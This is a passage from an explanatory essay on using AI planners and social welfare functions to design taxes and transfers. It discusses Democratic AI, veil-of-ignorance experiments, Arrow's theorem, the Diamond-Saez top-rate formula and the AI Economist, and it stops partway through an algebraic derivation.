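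Experts also influence the survey approach more than it might seem, because someone has to decide whether to use the median or the mean, whether to drop confused respondents, and whether to correct for exaggerated risks. In the town, either of the first two choices can switch the policy from A to B. Analysts should therefore publish their choices before anyone knows which policy each would lead to.

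The case for relying on past policy is that it has survived elections, bargaining and experience. Lockwood and Weinzierl think long public argument over taxes may have captured priorities that philosophers have missed. But they also report that only a minority of Americans think the average citizen influences officials, and that a substantial majority say high earners should pay more tax. Their survey suggests that such answers may change with the information people receive, so opinion polls don't prove that the tax schedule is wrong either.

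Using these weights to design taxes is also circular. The method finds the weights that would make the existing tax schedule the best one. If a designer gives those weights to an optimiser, along with the same assumptions about how people behave, it will return the existing schedule. The result can't show that the schedule is unfair, because the designer has assumed that it isn't. This makes implied weights a poor objective for a tax planner, but they are still useful for showing officials what their policies imply and asking whether they agree.

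Cooper and colleagues want to limit how any such numbers are used. They argue that some rights should hold regardless of the result of the welfare calculation, and that a system that needs their estimates should operate only under human supervision, at least for now and perhaps always.

A council can follow that advice by having the system test every value of α that someone has seriously defended and report where the best policy changes. For A and B, the change comes at 0.5, in the middle of the survey estimates, so the council has to decide. If policy A left Dev at 6 instead of 9, B would score higher at every α from zero upwards, and the council wouldn't need to choose a value.

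## Letting people choose the rule by vote or behind a veil of ignorance

A council that can't agree on α could give up on a formula and let the people affected choose between policies. Engineers would then train a system to design policies that people like them will choose. Nobody would have to say how many points of Dev's welfare are worth one of Carl's, a kind of question that about a fifth of British survey respondents said made no sense to them.

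### Democratic AI

The founding experiment came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) gave a planner a single goal, to win votes from people playing an investment game, and no welfare formula.

In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive the same amount as each other, between 2 and 10. Players decide how many coins to keep and how many to put in a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the four. Suppose a rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, while three poor players have 2 coins each and put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three familiar rules would divide it like this:

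| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Rich player ends with | Each poor player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | What each player put in | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | The fraction of their coins each player put in | 7.5 | 5.0 |

If the rich player had contributed nothing, they would have ended with 12.4 coins under equal shares and 10 under the liberal egalitarian rule. But when the rich player stops contributing, the fund shrinks and there is less for everyone, so a popular rule has to pay the poor majority well while keeping the rich player contributing.

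The researchers trained the planner in four steps:

1. They recorded about 4,000 people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate them.
2. They gave these imitation players a voting formula. The more a rule paid a player relative to the coins that player started with, the likelier the player was to vote for it.
3. The planner used reinforcement learning to win as many of these votes as it could against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other standard rules in simulation.
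4. New groups of people played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again for money. The researchers added the new data and repeated the process.

| Rival | Votes for the planner's rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A planner trained on "rational" players | 421 of 736 | 57.2% |

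The narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how equally the players started. The planner's rule took 64.5% of the votes when everyone had 10 coins, but only 47.4% in the two most unequal settings, which isn't reliably different from an even split. The study's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), reports those two settings separately. When the poor players had 2 coins each, the planner's rule took 43.5%, although the imitation players had given it 51.3%. Votes within a group aren't independent, so the shortfall could be chance. Even so, the planner hadn't improved on a rule that philosophers had already described when inequality was greatest.

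The rule the planner found resembles the liberal egalitarian one, with an added penalty. It pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The researchers gave the planner no memory of earlier rounds so that they could draw its whole rule on a simple chart and see how it worked, and an auditor would want to be able to inspect a tax planner's rule in the same way.

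The penalty makes the rule risky to copy. Every player in the game could put in half their coins, so a player who didn't was choosing not to. Carl may be unable to work, but a benefits system with this rule would treat him as a free rider, even though the players never voted on a case like his.

The "rational" players in the table were simulations that tried only to maximise their own coins. The planner trained on them paid mostly the three poor players, presumably because they had most of the votes. With real people, the rich players soon stopped contributing, and the poor players lost out too. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two planners did about equally well. Data on real behaviour therefore seems to matter most when people start unequal.

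People also found the job hard. The researchers trained 61 former players for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won as referees. When the rich player had 10 coins and the others had 4, players preferred the planner's rule to these referees 63.3% of the time. The referees tended to give poor players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. However, they had practised on only a few games, while the planner had trained on millions.

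*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by much of the same team, describes two follow-ups that used the same game. One began with a random rule and improved it through about seven cycles of human votes, so the researchers didn't have to choose any rivals for training. The final rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. In the other, simulated players adapted quickly to each policy while the planner changed slowly, and the resulting policy also worked with real players. The review also warns that people may act strategically. If residents know that their choices will train next year's tax rule, some may choose whatever pushes the rule in their favour.

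### Majorities and minorities

Players in the game voted mostly out of self-interest. Koster and colleagues asked them seven questions about the two rules, and the best predictor of a player's vote was which rule the player expected to do better under. A planner that maximises such votes learns what benefits most people, even though it can be very bad for the rest.

Suppose a policy gives 600 residents 0.1 points of welfare each and takes 7 points from each of ten disabled residents. It wins by 600 votes to 10, but it lowers total welfare by 10 points, so it would be rejected even under a rule that simply adds up everyone's welfare.

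Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think it is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in real income distributions. But the minority in the game also had unusual power, since the rich player could punish a greedy majority by keeping the coins, while Carl has nothing to withhold. They mention that a designer could add constraints to protect particular groups, but don't recommend it, and they stress that elected officials should decide whether to adopt any policy the method produces.

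### Choosing without knowing one's own position

John Rawls's veil of ignorance is meant to keep self-interest out of the choice. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested it in five studies with 2,508 people in Britain. They told each participant that four people would harvest trees with help from an AI assistant. Some fields had many trees and others few, and a larger harvest meant a larger bonus. The participant chose whether the assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible. Some chose before learning which field they had, and the others chose afterwards.

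People who didn't know their field were more likely to choose help for the disadvantaged than people who did. Their odds of choosing it were 9.3 times as high in the first study, 2.6 and 2.2 times in the two largest, and 4.5 times in the fourth, where participants knew that the other players were bots. A chart in DeepMind's summary, *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), shows that almost three-quarters of people behind the veil chose it.

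The fifth study found no significant effect, although the summary also describes the pattern as consistent across all five. In that study, participants saw charts of the outcomes labeled "Principle A" and "Principle B". The analysis included only 196 people, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the words "most disadvantaged" may have produced some of the sympathy in the other four studies.

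Weidinger and colleagues then gave each participant a new field and asked which instructions they would choose for another round. The interesting cases are people who had gained from their first choice and would now lose by it. This table shows how many of them kept it in the second study:

| First choice | Made without knowing their field | Made knowing their field |
|---|---|---|
| Help the most disadvantaged | 66% | 30% |
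| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

Two-thirds is impressive, but the second choice was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping their principle. The comparison with the last column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because participants there knew they were in a poor field when they chose to help poor fields. Many probably chose what benefited them, so it isn't surprising that they switched when their field changed. The veil may have shown who already cared about the worst off without strengthening anyone's commitment.

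In the first study, mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. This counts against the view that people choose to help the worst off only as insurance. However, the researchers asked for explanations after the round, when "it was fair" was an easy justification to give.

The experiments also offered only two principles. In earlier laboratory studies, Norman Frohlich and colleagues found support for a mixed principle that guarantees everyone a minimum and makes the total above it as high as possible. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported in 2019 that veil reasoning made people favour the greater good in dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Veil reasoning therefore doesn't lead people to the same formula in every kind of case. Their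 choices depend on the options, and probably on whether they imagine having an equal chance of being anyone.

A town would have a more basic problem, since Ana already knows who she is. Asking residents about rules that start in twenty years would be a rough substitute for the veil of ignorance, because few people know how much they will earn or how healthy they will be by then.

### Learning the formula from comparisons

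People's choices can also reveal a formula. Suppose a councillor prefers policy B, which gives Carl, Ana and Dev 4 each, to policy A, which gives them 1, 4 and 9. If the councillor follows the power formula, α must be above 0.5. If the councillor also prefers A to 3 each, α must be below about 1.23. If the councillor prefers A even to 3.5 each, α must be below about 0.86.

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, worked out how many such comparisons a system needs. They use power means, which rank policies the same way as the power formula if their exponent is 1 − α. If everybody's welfare counts equally, the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a million residents need about twice as many as a thousand. If the system must also learn a separate weight for each resident, the number proven to be enough rises about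 2,000-fold over the same increase in population. That number is four times as large if the councillor gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, and 25 times as large if the error rate is 40%.

These results assume that the system is given each policy's effect on everyone's welfare, though working out those effects is the harder problem in practice. They also assume that the answers come from one decision-maker with one formula, but a system that learns from a whole town has to combine answers from people who disagree.

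Developers already face this problem with language models. They usually show people two answers at a time, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model on these choices to score answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with enough data and a flexible enough model, these scores rank the answers as the Borda count would. This voting rule ranks options by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative.

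Suppose 60 of 100 residents rank a tax cut first, new housing second and disability grants third. The other 40 rank housing first, grants second and the tax cut third. The tax cut wins 60% of the votes against either alternative. Housing wins 40% against the tax cut and 100% against grants, an average of 70%, so the Borda count picks housing. This seems a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks housing last.

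Two technical details can reverse the result:

- Many developers first replace the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces a different voting rule, which counts how many contests each option wins. The tax cut wins both of its contests and comes first.
- Someone might add a second tax cut that is almost identical but has a clumsier form, so everyone likes it slightly less. The original now beats its copy 100% of the time, which raises its average to 73%. Housing loses to both tax cuts and falls to 60%.

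An engineer could make either change while tidying the data, without realising that it decides who gets the money.

Asking each person for only one comparison also hides who keeps losing. Suppose half of a town ranks three policies X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. In another town, half the residents rank them X, Z, Y and half Y, Z, X. Residents of both towns split evenly on every pair. But nobody ranks Y last in the first town or Z last in the second, so a system that sees only one comparison per person couldn't tell which policy would spare everyone their worst outcome. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to reveal what a more egalitarian objective favours.

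### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

Majority voting can also fail to produce any ranking. Suppose Ana, the Bensons and Carl vote on how to divide the town's $1,200. Each household has one vote and votes for whichever division pays it more.

| Division | Ana | The Bensons | Carl | Loses 2 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $700 | $500 | $0 | Second |
| Second | $0 | $700 | $500 | Third |
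| Third | $500 | $0 | $700 | First |

The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Arrow's theorem shows that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, no method of turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always gives a complete ranking without cycles.
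2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
3. The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preference between any two options always becomes the collective one.

There are several ways to avoid the theorem's result. One is to offer only two options, because majority voting then meets the conditions, apart from possible ties. Democratic AI asked people to choose between two rules at a time. Comparing many rules in pairs can produce a cycle, but Koster and colleagues found none in their simulated contests.

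Another solution is to limit the first condition. If the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from 20% to 50%, and each voter likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite, the median voter's favourite beats every other rate. This helps with choosing a single tax rate, but not with dividing a fixed sum among three or more groups, where any division can lose a majority vote to another.

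The Borda count gives up the third condition, which is why a near-copy of the tax cut could put the original ahead of housing.

The remaining way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use welfare numbers that are comparable between people, as Layard and Oparina do with life satisfaction. Anyone who trains a planner only on rankings lacks this information and must drop one of Arrow's conditions instead.

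### Who counts, and how

Even a perfect voting method needs a list of voters. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who wants an AI to follow society's views has to make three decisions first. The DeepMind researchers made all three:

| Decision | Democratic AI | Veil of ignorance experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Whose views to include | Online workers in Britain and the US | Online workers in Britain with at least 200 earlier studies |
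| How to measure them | A vote after playing under two rules | A choice between two principles |
| How to combine them | The planner maximises total votes | No combining, since one person chooses for the group |

Baum thinks designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because any process for deciding who gets a vote needs some voters to begin with. For example, men had to vote to give women the vote. These decisions can greatly affect the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The rates ran from −6%, which makes later benefits worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes later benefits worthless. Much of the difference seems to come from how researchers measured people's preferences. People also contradict themselves. An environmentalist may drive fast, for example, and designers have to tell the system whether to follow what she does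 or what she says.

Combining people's views is also hard because some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything. If one resident thinks the state must never take earned income and another thinks it must never let anyone go hungry, a system that treats both views as infinitely strong can't add them up. Capping the strength of each view makes the sum possible but misrepresents both people.

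Baum concludes that "society's view" doesn't exist until someone has made these decisions, and that this weakens the case for training an AI on it. A town already has an electoral roll and a council, though, so the vendor needn't decide who votes. The roll still excludes people whom a welfare formula can count, such as the two Benson children.

### A language model as the impartial judge

Rawls asked people to set aside their class, race and sex, which nobody can fully do. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests using a language model as the judge, since it has no class, race or sex, though its training text contains the views of people who do. Neuman thinks such a model might reach impartiality by combining many points of view, whereas Rawls tried to remove them.

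Neuman's draft paper offers no evidence that this works. Its abstract mentions data comparing people with models before and after fine-tuning, but the paper only proposes experiments. Neuman acknowledges that a model favouring the poor might be reasoning as Rawls did, but might also be averaging its training text, repeating the outlook of the educated people who wrote most of it, or using phrases that its developers rewarded.

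The proposed tests could help to separate these explanations, and a town could run them on its own model:

- Ask the model to choose a policy with no assigned identity, then as a rich or poor resident, then as someone who doesn't know which resident they will be. An impartial judge's answer shouldn't depend on whether it is speaking as Dev or as Carl.
- Specify an equal chance of being each resident. Maximising expected welfare then favours policy A, while priority for the worst off favours policy B.
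- Replace familiar groups with invented ones, and make a historically powerful group the poorest. A model that follows need should help whoever is worst off, whatever the label.
- Compare the model before and after its developers fine-tuned it, to see which stage produced the preference.

Models have changed their divisions when they became one of the recipients, or when only the format of the question changed, which gives some reason for doubt.

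Passing every test would show that a model is consistent, but not that its ranking is right or that anyone has to accept it. Neuman wants models only to advise, for instance by pointing out whose interests a proposal leaves out. He also rejects having a model imitate poor or disabled residents instead of consulting them, because a government that owes Carl a hearing can't meet that duty by asking a model what he would say.

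## Turning the objective into taxes and transfers

Suppose the town has decided, by survey, vote or argument, that a dollar for Carl counts ten times as much as a dollar for Dev. It still has to work out how much to tax Dev. If he responds to a high rate by closing his practice on Fridays, there will be less money for Carl, so the town has to combine its moral weights with a prediction of what taxpayers will do. Economists have studied how to do this for more than fifty years. Since 2020, several groups have also trained AI planners to do it in simulated economies.

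### The problem Mirrlees posed

Say Ana earns her $800 a month by working 40 hours at $20 an hour. Dev, at $200 an hour, could earn the same in four hours. If the town knew what each of them was able to earn, it could charge Dev a fixed sum that he would owe however little he worked. But a tax office can observe only what people earn, not what they could earn. If it takes nearly everything above $800 and gives generous grants to people who earn $800, Dev may decide to work four hours a month and collect a grant.

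In 1971 the economist James Mirrlees turned this into a mathematical problem. The planner looks for the tax schedule with the highest social welfare score, given that the budget has to balance and that people will work as much as suits them under that schedule. The full solution is complicated, but for the highest earners there is a short formula, which Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, derive and apply to the United States:

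Top marginal tax rate = (1 − g) ÷ (1 − g + a × e)

The moral judgement is the choice of g, the welfare weight on top earners, which measures how much an extra dollar for them counts compared with a dollar of public revenue. At g = 0 the planner ignores their losses, and at g = 1 it has no reason to move money from them to the treasury, so the rate is zero.

The other two numbers are factual. The thinness of the top tail, a, is the average income of people above a high threshold divided by the gap between that average and the threshold. The top 1% of American taxpayers started at about $400,000 in 2007 and averaged about $1.2 million, so a = 1.2 ÷ (1.2 − 0.4) = 1.5. If they had averaged $600,000, a would have been 3, and a higher tax rate would have raised much less revenue. In the US data, a stays close to 1.5 for any threshold above about $300,000.

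The last number, e, is the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which reported income rises when the share people keep rises by 1%. Diamond and Saez use 0.25, which they call a mid-range estimate.

### A one-point increase

The formula comes from asking what happens if the government raises the top rate by one percentage point. The average top earner has $800,000 above the threshold and would pay $8,000 more if nothing else changed. But top earners also report less income, and the treasury loses the tax on the missing part. That loss grows as the rate rises, as this table shows for e = 0.25:

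| Top rate before the increase | Extra tax if nobody reacts | Tax lost because people report less | Net gain per top earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5% | $8,000 | $2,200 | $5,800 |
| 57% | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 73% | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

A planner with g = 0 raises the rate to 73%, where the net gain reaches zero. A planner with g = 0.5 counts the top earner's $8,000 loss as $4,000, so it stops at 57%, where the treasury's net gain has fallen to $4,000. If e is 0.5 instead of 0.25, every figure in the third column doubles, and the planner with g = 0 also stops at 57%.

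| Welfare weight on top earners | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 73% | 57% | 43% |
| g = 0.25 | 67% | 50% | 36% |
| g = 0.5 | 57% | 40% | 27% |

People therefore can't tell from tax rates alone whether two planners disagree about morals or about facts. One councillor may want 57% because she thinks a dollar for the rich counts half as much as a dollar of revenue. Another may want 57% because he gives the rich no weight but expects them to react strongly to the tax. If better evidence shows that e is 0.25, she will stay at 57% and he will want 73%. An AI planner should report the weight and the elasticity behind its rate separately, so that people know which of the two they are arguing about.

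These rates include every tax on an extra dollar of earnings. Diamond and Saez's 73% is therefore comparable with the 42.5% that top American earners then faced from federal and state income taxes, Medicare tax and sales taxes combined, not with the 35% federal income tax rate alone.

### From inequality aversion to a rate

A designer who has chosen α can calculate g. In 2007 the average income of the top 1% was about 26 times that of the median family. If we use the median family's weight as a rough estimate of the value of public revenue, g is about 1 ÷ 26^α.

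| α on income | g | Top rate if e = 0.25 | Top rate if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 43% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 68% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 72% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 73% | 57% |

Raising α above 1 barely changes the top tax rate, because the weight on top earners is already close to zero. A utilitarian who thinks welfare follows the logarithm of income would therefore set almost the same top rate as someone who follows maximin. The rate is much more sensitive to α between 0 and 0.5. Surveys about transfers between people usually find values between 0.1 and 0.5, which give top rates from 43% to 68% when e is 0.25.

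If e is 0.25, concern for the poor cannot justify a top rate above 73%. Above that rate, a tax cut would raise revenue and benefit top earners, so only someone who wanted top earners to be worse off for its own sake would object. People who think high earners are entitled to their income would choose a higher g. Saez and Stantcheva calculated a top rate of 47% for equality of opportunity, which fits the formula with g at 0.34 and e at 0.5.

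At lower incomes, the formula has the same form but uses the average weight on everyone above a given income and a measure of how many people earn that income relative to the number who earn more. A higher rate at $40,000 discourages people who earn about $40,000 from earning more, but it collects money from everyone above that income. The shape of the income distribution can therefore determine whether rates should rise or fall with income, even when the planner's moral views stay the same.

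Low earners need separate treatment because taxes and benefits mainly affect whether they work at all. Diamond and Saez recommend subsidising low earnings and then withdrawing the subsidy as income rises, which produces high effective marginal tax rates over that range. But an earnings subsidy gives nothing to people who can't work, so a town that adopted one would still need a separate benefit for people like Carl.

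### An elasticity that the law can change

Part of e reflects tax avoidance, so it isn't purely a fact about human nature. American executives rushed to exercise their stock options in 1992, before the top rate rose in 1993. This made reported income look very sensitive to tax, but the executives had mostly changed when they received income, not how hard they worked. As of 2011, Diamond and Saez knew of no compelling study that found large changes in real economic activity among top earners in response to taxes.

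One set of estimates they cite puts the elasticity at 0.57 for high earners' taxable income and 0.17 for their income before deductions. With g = 0, the formula gives top rates of 54% and 80%, respectively. A government that closed loopholes could therefore justify a higher rate without changing its moral view. A planner that can change only the rates will take the loopholes as given and choose a lower rate.

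The formula also leaves out effects on other people's pay. *Tax Incidence and Implications* presents a model in which high top tax rates raise the wages of the top 1% relative to everyone else's, so everyone else bears part of the tax. In that model, the best top rate is lower than the simple formula implies.

Economists are now applying the same approach to AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that a government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones. This condition also depends on how workers respond, so a welfare function alone can't determine when the tax should start.

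### The AI Economist

The formula works best when each person's response is stable and doesn't affect anyone else. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) tries to do without those assumptions. It simulates a small economy where workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Workers differ in skill, which determines how many coins they earn per house. Their utility rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with labour. Most of the experiments had four workers, and later ones had up to ten.

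The planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can see what workers own and earn but not their skill, so it faces the problem Mirrlees posed.

The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error, which makes training unstable. A new tax may make building no longer worthwhile for a worker that has just learned to build, and the planner then learns from the behavior of a worker that hasn't yet adapted. Zheng and colleagues first trained the workers without taxes, then introduced taxes and gradually raised the cap on the marginal rate from 10% to 100%. They also rewarded the planner for varying its rates, so that it wouldn't settle on a schedule too early.

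The planner had two possible objectives. The first was equality (based on 1 minus the Gini coefficient) multiplied by total output. The second was the sum of workers' welfare, with each worker's welfare divided by their pre-tax income. The researchers called the second objective utilitarian, although it gives poorer workers extra weight.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, the version published in *Science Advances*, first checked the method in a simple economy with one period, where theory supplies the right answer. The planner found the same schedule as the formula. In the world with trading and building, it did better than the formula:

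| Comparison | Result for the AI planner |
|---|---|
| No taxes (2020 version) | 47% more equality, 11% less output |
| Saez formula, equality × output (2020 version) | 16% higher |
| Saez formula, equality × output (2022 version, four workers) | 12% higher |
| Saez formula, weighted welfare (2022 version, four workers) | 8% higher |

The planner also scored higher than the 2018 US federal tax rates. Its rates were higher than the federal ones on the very highest incomes and lower on the incomes just below them.

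The comparison is a little unfair to the formula, which wasn't designed to maximise equality times output. A planner trained on exactly that score should have an advantage. The formula also needs an elasticity, which is hard to measure in a real economy. According to *The AI Economist* (2021), a preprint of the published article, economists lack data on what would have happened under other policies. A poor estimate can change the top rate a lot. With a = 1.5 and g = 0, the formula gives 57% for an elasticity of 0.5 and 40% for an elasticity of 1.

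Part of the planner's advantage seems to come from effects that the formula leaves out. Low-skilled workers learned to gather materials and sell them to the high-skilled worker, who built houses. Under the formula's taxes, the high-skilled worker gathered more materials itself and bought fewer, so the others earned less from trade. The AI planner's taxes encouraged it to buy more, which moved money to the poorer workers before any redistribution.

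The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first $100,000 and 20% on anything above that. Someone who earns $100,000 in each of two years pays $100,000 in total, but someone who earns $200,000 in one year and nothing in the next pays only $70,000. The most skilled worker learned to alternate between high and low incomes in this way without being programmed to. It couldn't hide income, so the experiment covers legal avoidance but not evasion.

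### The test with people

Unlike most later planners, the 2020 version was tested with people. American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, played a version of the game in groups of four, with real money at stake. They played under four tax systems in random order and earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour. The AI planner's tax schedule was fixed in advance, with its highest rates on middle incomes.

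Among the 58 players in the first batch, the schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times output and better than having no taxes. Among the 51 in the second batch, it did better than all three alternatives on a welfare measure that gave poorer players more weight. This is encouraging for a schedule that had never been tried on people, but the game was different from the one the planner was trained in. The researchers removed trading because players found it too hard to use, so the experiment couldn't test the benefit of encouraging trade. They also cut the income thresholds to a third of their original values because people produced less than the simulated workers.

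The players did things that the simulated workers had not, such as trapping each other in corners. The analysis left out 14 of the 125 games because their total output was under 1,000 coins. Many of those games had connection problems, but excluding low-output games could also hide a tax system that made people give up.

Salesforce uses results from the simulator to claim that AI designs better tax policies, but Zheng and colleagues say in the article that their conclusions are not meant for the real world.

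### Planners and taxpayers made of language models

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of training, including 400 million simulated steps in the second phase of the AI Economist's training. A language model can instead read the results of earlier tax years and propose the next tax schedule. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model for the planner and for each of 100 workers. The workers' earning power follows American census data, and each has a short biography. One is an entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as "a punishment for success".

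Each worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. The planner adjusts the rates in the seven US tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points at a time, and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. Its objective divides each worker's welfare by their income and adds up the results. The planner reached about 90% of the best attainable score when workers had at least 128 steps to adjust to each new schedule, but 62% when they had only eight. Its score was 93% higher than under the US rates, while a schedule the researchers tuned by hand scored 114% higher.

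The tuned schedule may not be the best attainable. The researchers started from the planner's own solution, made small changes to the tax rates, and kept the best result, so they could have missed a better schedule with quite different rates.

The 93% gain also depends on an unusual assumption about welfare. A language model decides whether each worker is satisfied with the tax system, and dissatisfaction can halve the worker's welfare. The example entrepreneur is satisfied if he keeps at least 65% of his next dollar and pays less than 25% of his income overall. The planner can therefore score well by setting rates that the workers don't resent, even if nobody's income or working hours change much. Real people's resentment of taxes matters too, but the simulated workers' opinions came from a prompt.

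In another experiment, the workers elected the planner. With three workers, two kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off than the other two. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every tax year, and welfare rose and fell sharply, sometimes exceeding its level under a fixed tax schedule. The voters and candidates were all language models, whereas people voted in DeepMind's Democratic AI.

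In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model even more freedom. They had it set taxes for 50 simulated households over 120 months and told it to build the society it considered best. They scored it on equality times productivity, which the instructions didn't mention as a goal. The model performed much like the US rates and the Saez formula for the first 40 months and better than both after that, though inflation was lower under the formula. When they replaced the original model with GPT-4o, GPT-4o's lead slipped after month 100.

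### Planners since 2025

Later systems have mostly extended the AI Economist's design. The planner in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) can't observe workers' building skills and changes its taxes every 100 steps. It outperformed a rival method that pursued more equality but lost a lot of output.

The town might worry more about Dev moving away than about him working less. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which several governments tax their own households and compete for capital that can move. Each government maximises the logarithm of output times (1 − Gini). When a government's capital tax is above the average, capital leaves in proportion to the difference. With two governments, the paper's training method produced Gini coefficients for income and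 wealth about 5% lower, and output 4.1% higher, than a standard method did. This is progress in training planners, but the comparison doesn't show that the resulting taxes are better than any real country's. A finance minister would most want to know how readily capital moves, but the researchers chose that value themselves.

Designers can change the moral weights in some of these simulators without rebuilding them. *ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024) gives the government a welfare weight for each household. Setting every weight to 1 makes the government's objective utilitarian, and putting all the weight on the household with the least savings makes it maximin. The paper's own weights fall as savings rise but never go below a minimum. A town could run the same simulated economy with each set of weights and see how much the taxes change.

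### Simulated responses and real ones

The experiments show that a planner can find good taxes once someone gives it an objective and a population to train on. The AI Economist's success in the simple economy is good evidence, because the right answer there was already known. Simulations can also expose loopholes before a law passes, such as lowering one's tax by alternating high and low incomes. This is probably their most useful role at present.

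These simulations can't establish how much real people would change their behaviour. In the AI Economist, workers' reactions follow from a formula for how much they like coins and dislike labour. In the LLM Economist, they also depend on a small language model's predictions of what an entrepreneur or a teacher would do. With more training, the planner learns more about these simulated workers, but not about a real person like Dev. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the AI Economist's advantage depends on the chosen welfare function and on people responding only in ways the model includes.

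Simulations have produced opposite results on whether taxes reduce output. In the AI Economist, output was highest without taxes. In TaxAgent, the economy without taxes had the lowest productivity and more than 10% unemployment. The two studies measure productivity differently and simulate different economies, but a government that relied on only one would get a clear answer that the other contradicts.

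Evidence from past tax changes could narrow the disagreement. Before trusting a simulator, a finance ministry could give it the tax law of 1992, announce the 1993 increase to the simulated taxpayers, and check whether they rush to cash in stock options as real executives did. A simulator without stock options would fail this test. The ministry should test with reforms that weren't used to build the simulator, because reproducing data it was fitted to would prove little.

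Diamond and Saez set three conditions for using any theoretical result in policy. The result should rest on a mechanism that matters in practice, hold under reasonable changes in the assumptions, and lead to a tax that is socially acceptable and not too complicated. The planners have mostly not met the first two. Schedules in which marginal rates rise, fall and rise again could also fail the third, since a worker might reasonably ask why someone earning slightly more pays a lower marginal rate.

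For now, a planner that reports a range of tax rates would be more useful to a town than one that reports a single best rate. The town could run the planner with elasticities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9 and with each welfare weight its councillors would defend. If the recommended rate changes mainly with the elasticity, the town should spend money on studying taxpayers. If it changes mainly with the weight, more data won't help much, and the councillors will have to decide how much weight to give Dev's dollar.

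## How a written objective departs from what was meant, and how to test it

A planner that searches thousands of tax schedules will also find the ones that score well because of a mistake in its objective. Designers can catch many of these mistakes on paper or in a small simulation, before the planner affects anyone's income.

### The weights inside equality times output

Since 2020, several AI planners have aimed to maximize equality multiplied by output, which sounds like a fair compromise between two things most people want. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* still used this product as its measure of social welfare in 2025. Simple algebra shows how much each person's income counts toward it.

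The 2021 preprint of *The AI Economist* defines equality as 1 minus a normalised Gini coefficient. If one of four people has everything, the ordinary coefficient is only 0.75, so the paper multiplies it by n ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of people, to make it 1. The paper measures output as the total number of coins people hold after taxes and transfers, and calculates the Gini coefficient from the same holdings.

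1. The ordinary Gini coefficient is the sum of the gaps between every pair of people, divided by n × total. Normalising it changes the divisor to (n − 1) × total.
2. Equality × output is therefore the total minus (sum of the gaps) ÷ (n − 1).
3. The gap between two people is their combined holdings minus twice the smaller holding. Each person belongs to n − 1 pairs, so the gaps add up to (n − 1) × total − 2 × (sum of the smaller holding in every pair).
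4. Putting this into step 2 makes the totals cancel, which leaves:

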